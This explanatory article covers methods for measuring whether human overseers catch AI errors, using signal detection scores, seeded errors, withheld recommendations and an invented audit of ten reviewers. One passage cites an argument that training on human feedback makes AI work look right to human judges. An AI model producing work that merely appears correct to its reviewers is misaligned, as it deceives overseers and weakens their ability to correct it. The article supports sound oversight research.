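*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, produced by a model trained on past admissions decisions. The researchers trained two models on different years of data, with about equal accuracy, and chose at random which model's score officers saw.

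The models disagreed about 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, typically by about two points. Among these applicants, the university admitted 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Deliberately showing officers a score that is too low could lose an applicant a place. This design avoids that ethical problem because nobody knew either model to be worse. A team with two similarly good versions of its own system could use the same design.

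The officers clearly weren't just following the score. They may have ignored it, or used it but discounted small differences. The margin of error also allows an effect of about one percentage point, a quarter of the admission rate in this group. The result also doesn't show that officers corrected errors. An officer who always favoured musicians would be just as unaffected by the score, and Lee and colleagues caution that the result doesn't establish that officers provided real oversight.

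This check would be hard to run on one officer. With 500 applications on which the models disagreed, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points, several times the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

A team can measure the output's influence more directly by withholding it altogether. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) separates what people would decide without a recommendation from how they respond to one. Suppose a lender takes the loans its system would recommend approving and hides the recommendation for a random half. Staff approve 40% of the loans when the recommendation is hidden and 55% when they see it. If no one rejects a loan because the system recommended approving it, the recommendation changes the decision on 15% of the loans. Staff would approve 40% and reject 45% with or without it.

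Recording the overseer's own judgement before she sees the AI's output helps to explain individual mistakes. If she accepts a wrong output although her own first answer was right, she deferred to the AI and may need more confidence or authority. If her first answer was also wrong, she needs knowledge or better information. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends this order because seeing the AI's reasoning can anchor a person's judgement. Recording a first answer takes more time, so a team may want to do it only for a random sample.

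Some overseers also have an automated checker that flags possible errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose testing people with and without it. If the person and the checker rely on independent evidence, and she combines the two well, then

sensitivity together² = her sensitivity alone² + the checker's sensitivity alone²

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a checker with 2.0 should reach 2.5 together. If they reach only 2.0, the reviewer is adding nothing, either because she defers to the checker or because both rely on the same evidence.

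Unaided tests are worth repeating because skill may fade. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may have caused the drop.

### An audit of ten overseers

Suppose ten overseers each review the same 100 outputs in random order. Fifty contain a seeded error and 50 are correct. At three minutes per output, the audit takes 50 hours of staff time. These are invented results:

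| Overseer | Seeded errors changed | Correct outputs changed | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 43 | 7 | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Chloe | 38 | 4 | 2.11 | 0.35 |
| Dev | 36 | 6 | 1.76 | 0.30 |
| Ela | 45 | 36 | 0.70 | −0.93 |
| Femi | 42 | 38 | 0.29 | −0.85 |
| Grace | 8 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| Hugo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Ines | 46 | 20 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
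| Jon | 25 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.88 |

The last two columns use the signal detection formulas. Ana's hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%, so her sensitivity is 0.842 − (−1.282) = 2.12 and her threshold is −½ × (0.842 − 1.282) = 0.22.

Hugo changed nothing, so his rate is 0%, and the formulas don't work at exactly 0% or 100%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard fix, replacing a rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of outputs. With 50 outputs, the replacement rate is 1%.

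Ana's hit rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the margin is about 11 points either way. The standard error of her sensitivity is about 0.3, so its true value is probably between 1.5 and 2.7. The audit clearly separates Ana from Ela, but not from Dev. Among ten equally skilled people, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest sensitivity scores about 0.9 apart.

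A larger test reduces the margin of error. Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 for someone with a 50% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate who sees 100 errors and 100 correct outputs. With 400 correct outputs, it falls to 0.16. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the correct outputs, which may well be easier to collect than convincing errors.

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev's corrections track errors. Ela and Femi are strict about everything, and changed more than 70% of the correct outputs. They would still have looked excellent in a test made up only of errors, where Ela's score is the second highest.

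Grace and Hugo accept almost everything. Hugo's sensitivity of zero doesn't show that he can't spot errors, because someone who never changes anything gives no evidence either way. The team could ask him how far he agrees with each output, as *EduPanel* did, or record his own judgement before showing him the output.

Ines and Jon don't fit any of these profiles. They are about as good as Dev at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but Ines changes too many correct outputs and Jon leaves half of the errors. Adding up all ten records would hide these differences and produce figures that don't describe anyone on the team. Overall, the team changed 65% of the errors and 24% of the correct outputs, for a sensitivity of about 1.1.

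### Seeded errors that are too easy or too common

Many countries require airports to seed baggage screening with fake threats, using software that projects pictures of guns or bombs onto X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from one European airport. About 34% showed a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or a threat where no terrorist would hide one. The share was 8% for threats in bags and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray.

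Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats, but some may have noticed that the threats were fake. The official measure also counts only hits, so a screener who flagged every bag would get a perfect score.

Errors that people write by hand may be easier to spot than an AI's own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI mistakes may not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback makes AI work look right to human judges. The test should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

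A team can get more realistic errors from old cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests judging past cases with ample time and resources, then comparing the results with what overseers catch under a normal workload. The test should also include errors in both directions. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 51% of the ratings that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

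Half of the outputs in the invented audit are wrong, far more than in most real work. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for targets in images. Cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose sharply, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the average shift may be exaggerated. Still, an audit with many errors probably measures sensitivity fairly well and makes overseers look more willing to correct the AI than they are at work.

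The log can help estimate the threshold an overseer uses on the job. Suppose 5% of ordinary outputs are wrong and Ana overrides 4% of all ordinary outputs. If her sensitivity is still 2.12, her hit rate on the job must be about 49%, down from 80% in the audit, and her false-alarm rate must be about 1.6%.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter among similar shapes. When the researchers added extra targets and gave feedback on them, students found more of the real targets and raised hardly any more false alarms. But the benefit was greatest for targets that matched the extra ones. A team that seeds one type of error could therefore make its overseers better at finding that type but not others.

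### Overseers who know, and answers in dispute

People may check a batch more carefully than usual if they know it is a test. Telling staff that seeded errors will appear from time to time, without saying where, is fairer than secrecy and reveals less than announcing each test. Someone must remove the errors before they affect anyone. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies only when this would not harm individuals or operators' performance.

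The answer key may also be wrong or open to dispute. *EduPanel* dropped eight of its 34 planted errors because the experts did not clearly agree or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Dropping them makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also removes the kind of case where overseers are most likely to differ.

The main reference answers in *EduPanel* came from one researcher who had seen the AI's comments. When *EduPanel* tried four other ways of setting them, the experts' ability to detect errors hardly changed, but the apparent improvement in their own scores after seeing the AI shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. A team can score its audit against more than one set of reference answers and put more trust in the results that stay similar.

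The key also has to come from outside the group, or it will probably contain any blind spot that all ten overseers share.

### What to do with each result

Ines and Jon mainly need a different threshold. The team can show them their two error rates and explain how the team weighs a missed error against a needless change. Feedback helped the pharmaceutical managers and the programmers who learned which of their solutions had failed, but not the forecasters who kept making costly adjustments. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, perhaps because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Occasional summaries may avoid this, but the evidence comes from a single publication.

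Telling Ela and Femi to change less would not help them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. They may lack training, or the material they are given may not reveal the errors. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on both the overseer's ability and how detectable the errors are. The team could give Ela the source documents for a random half of the outputs and see whether her sensitivity rises. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that a different kind of extra information, a list of the algorithm's inputs, helped the forecasters they studied.

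For numerical corrections, the team can subtract a known habit. If a planner lowers correct forecasts by 2 units on average, the team can add 2 units back. For yes-or-no decisions, the team can give more weight to people whose changes are more informative, as measured by their hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate. This ratio is 8 for Ana, 12.5 for Jon and 1.25 for Ela.

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong. If Ana changes an output, the chance that it was wrong rises to 47%. The chance rises to 58% if Jon changes it, but only to 12% if Ela does. If Ana and Jon both change it and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 92%.

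Such weights make sense only if reviewers' skill is stable. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that baggage screeners differ reliably in sensitivity over time. The weights also need caution, because Jon's false-alarm rate is based on only two false alarms, and two more would have halved his ratio.

Pooling helps or harms depending on the rule. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test found 71 of the planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. But counting anyone's flag also collects everyone's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If Ana, Ben and Chloe made independent mistakes, the two rules would compare as follows:

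| Rule | Errors changed | Correct outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Change if any of the three would | 99% | 29% |
| Change if at least two would | 90% | 3% |

A majority vote does better on both counts than any of the three alone, although shared blind spots would reduce the gain.

The team could also limit discretion to people who use it well. Under EU rules, baggage screeners who catch too few projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume work, though Riz à Porta and colleagues don't test whether this improves screening. A milder option is to let Femi's changes take effect only if a second person agrees. The bail results give some support to selecting people by past performance, because judges' earlier records predicted how they would do later. A retest with new outputs should come before any restriction, since the lowest score in any audit is probably due in part to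 bad luck.

Changing the advice is sometimes better than changing the overseer. In an online hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants made the best decisions with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. With it, they did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone.

### Where to send scarce review

Even good overseers can't check everything, so the team must choose which outputs they see. It can send them the cases most likely to need a change. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the 5% of decisions with the largest measured bias covered 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection. Reviewers would still have to recognise the harm. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes that conferences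 send spare reviewers to borderline papers, with AI deciding where reviews go but not whether a paper is good.

A different rule applies when a company wants accurate averages, such as survey results, rather than corrections to single outputs. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from a classic result in which the number of human answers to collect for each task is proportional to

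√(importance × variance the AI leaves unexplained / cost per answer)

In one study's survey of 68 questions, the unexplained variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If all questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the hardest should therefore get about three times as many human answers as the easiest. The study's method estimates these variances as the answers come in. It matched the accuracy of dividing answers evenly among the questions with up to 22.7% fewer answers in simulations, but only up to 4.5% fewer on the real survey.

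The most useful review today may not be the best one in the long run. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that a review can also train the reviewer and supply feedback that improves the AI. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time at one stage of a process, and the specialist there corrects 80% of its errors. At another stage, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and the specialist corrects 30% of its errors. Then 100 reviews would fix 8 errors at the first stage and 6 at the second. If practice raised the second specialist's correction rate to 60%, 100 reviews there would fix 12.

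With targeting, overseers never see the errors in outputs that the system classifies as safe. *When Should Humans Step In?* therefore recommends a full human review of a random sample. The sample also gives the team an estimate of the AI's real error rate. They need that estimate, along with Ana's override rate, to work out how many errors she catches in ordinary work.
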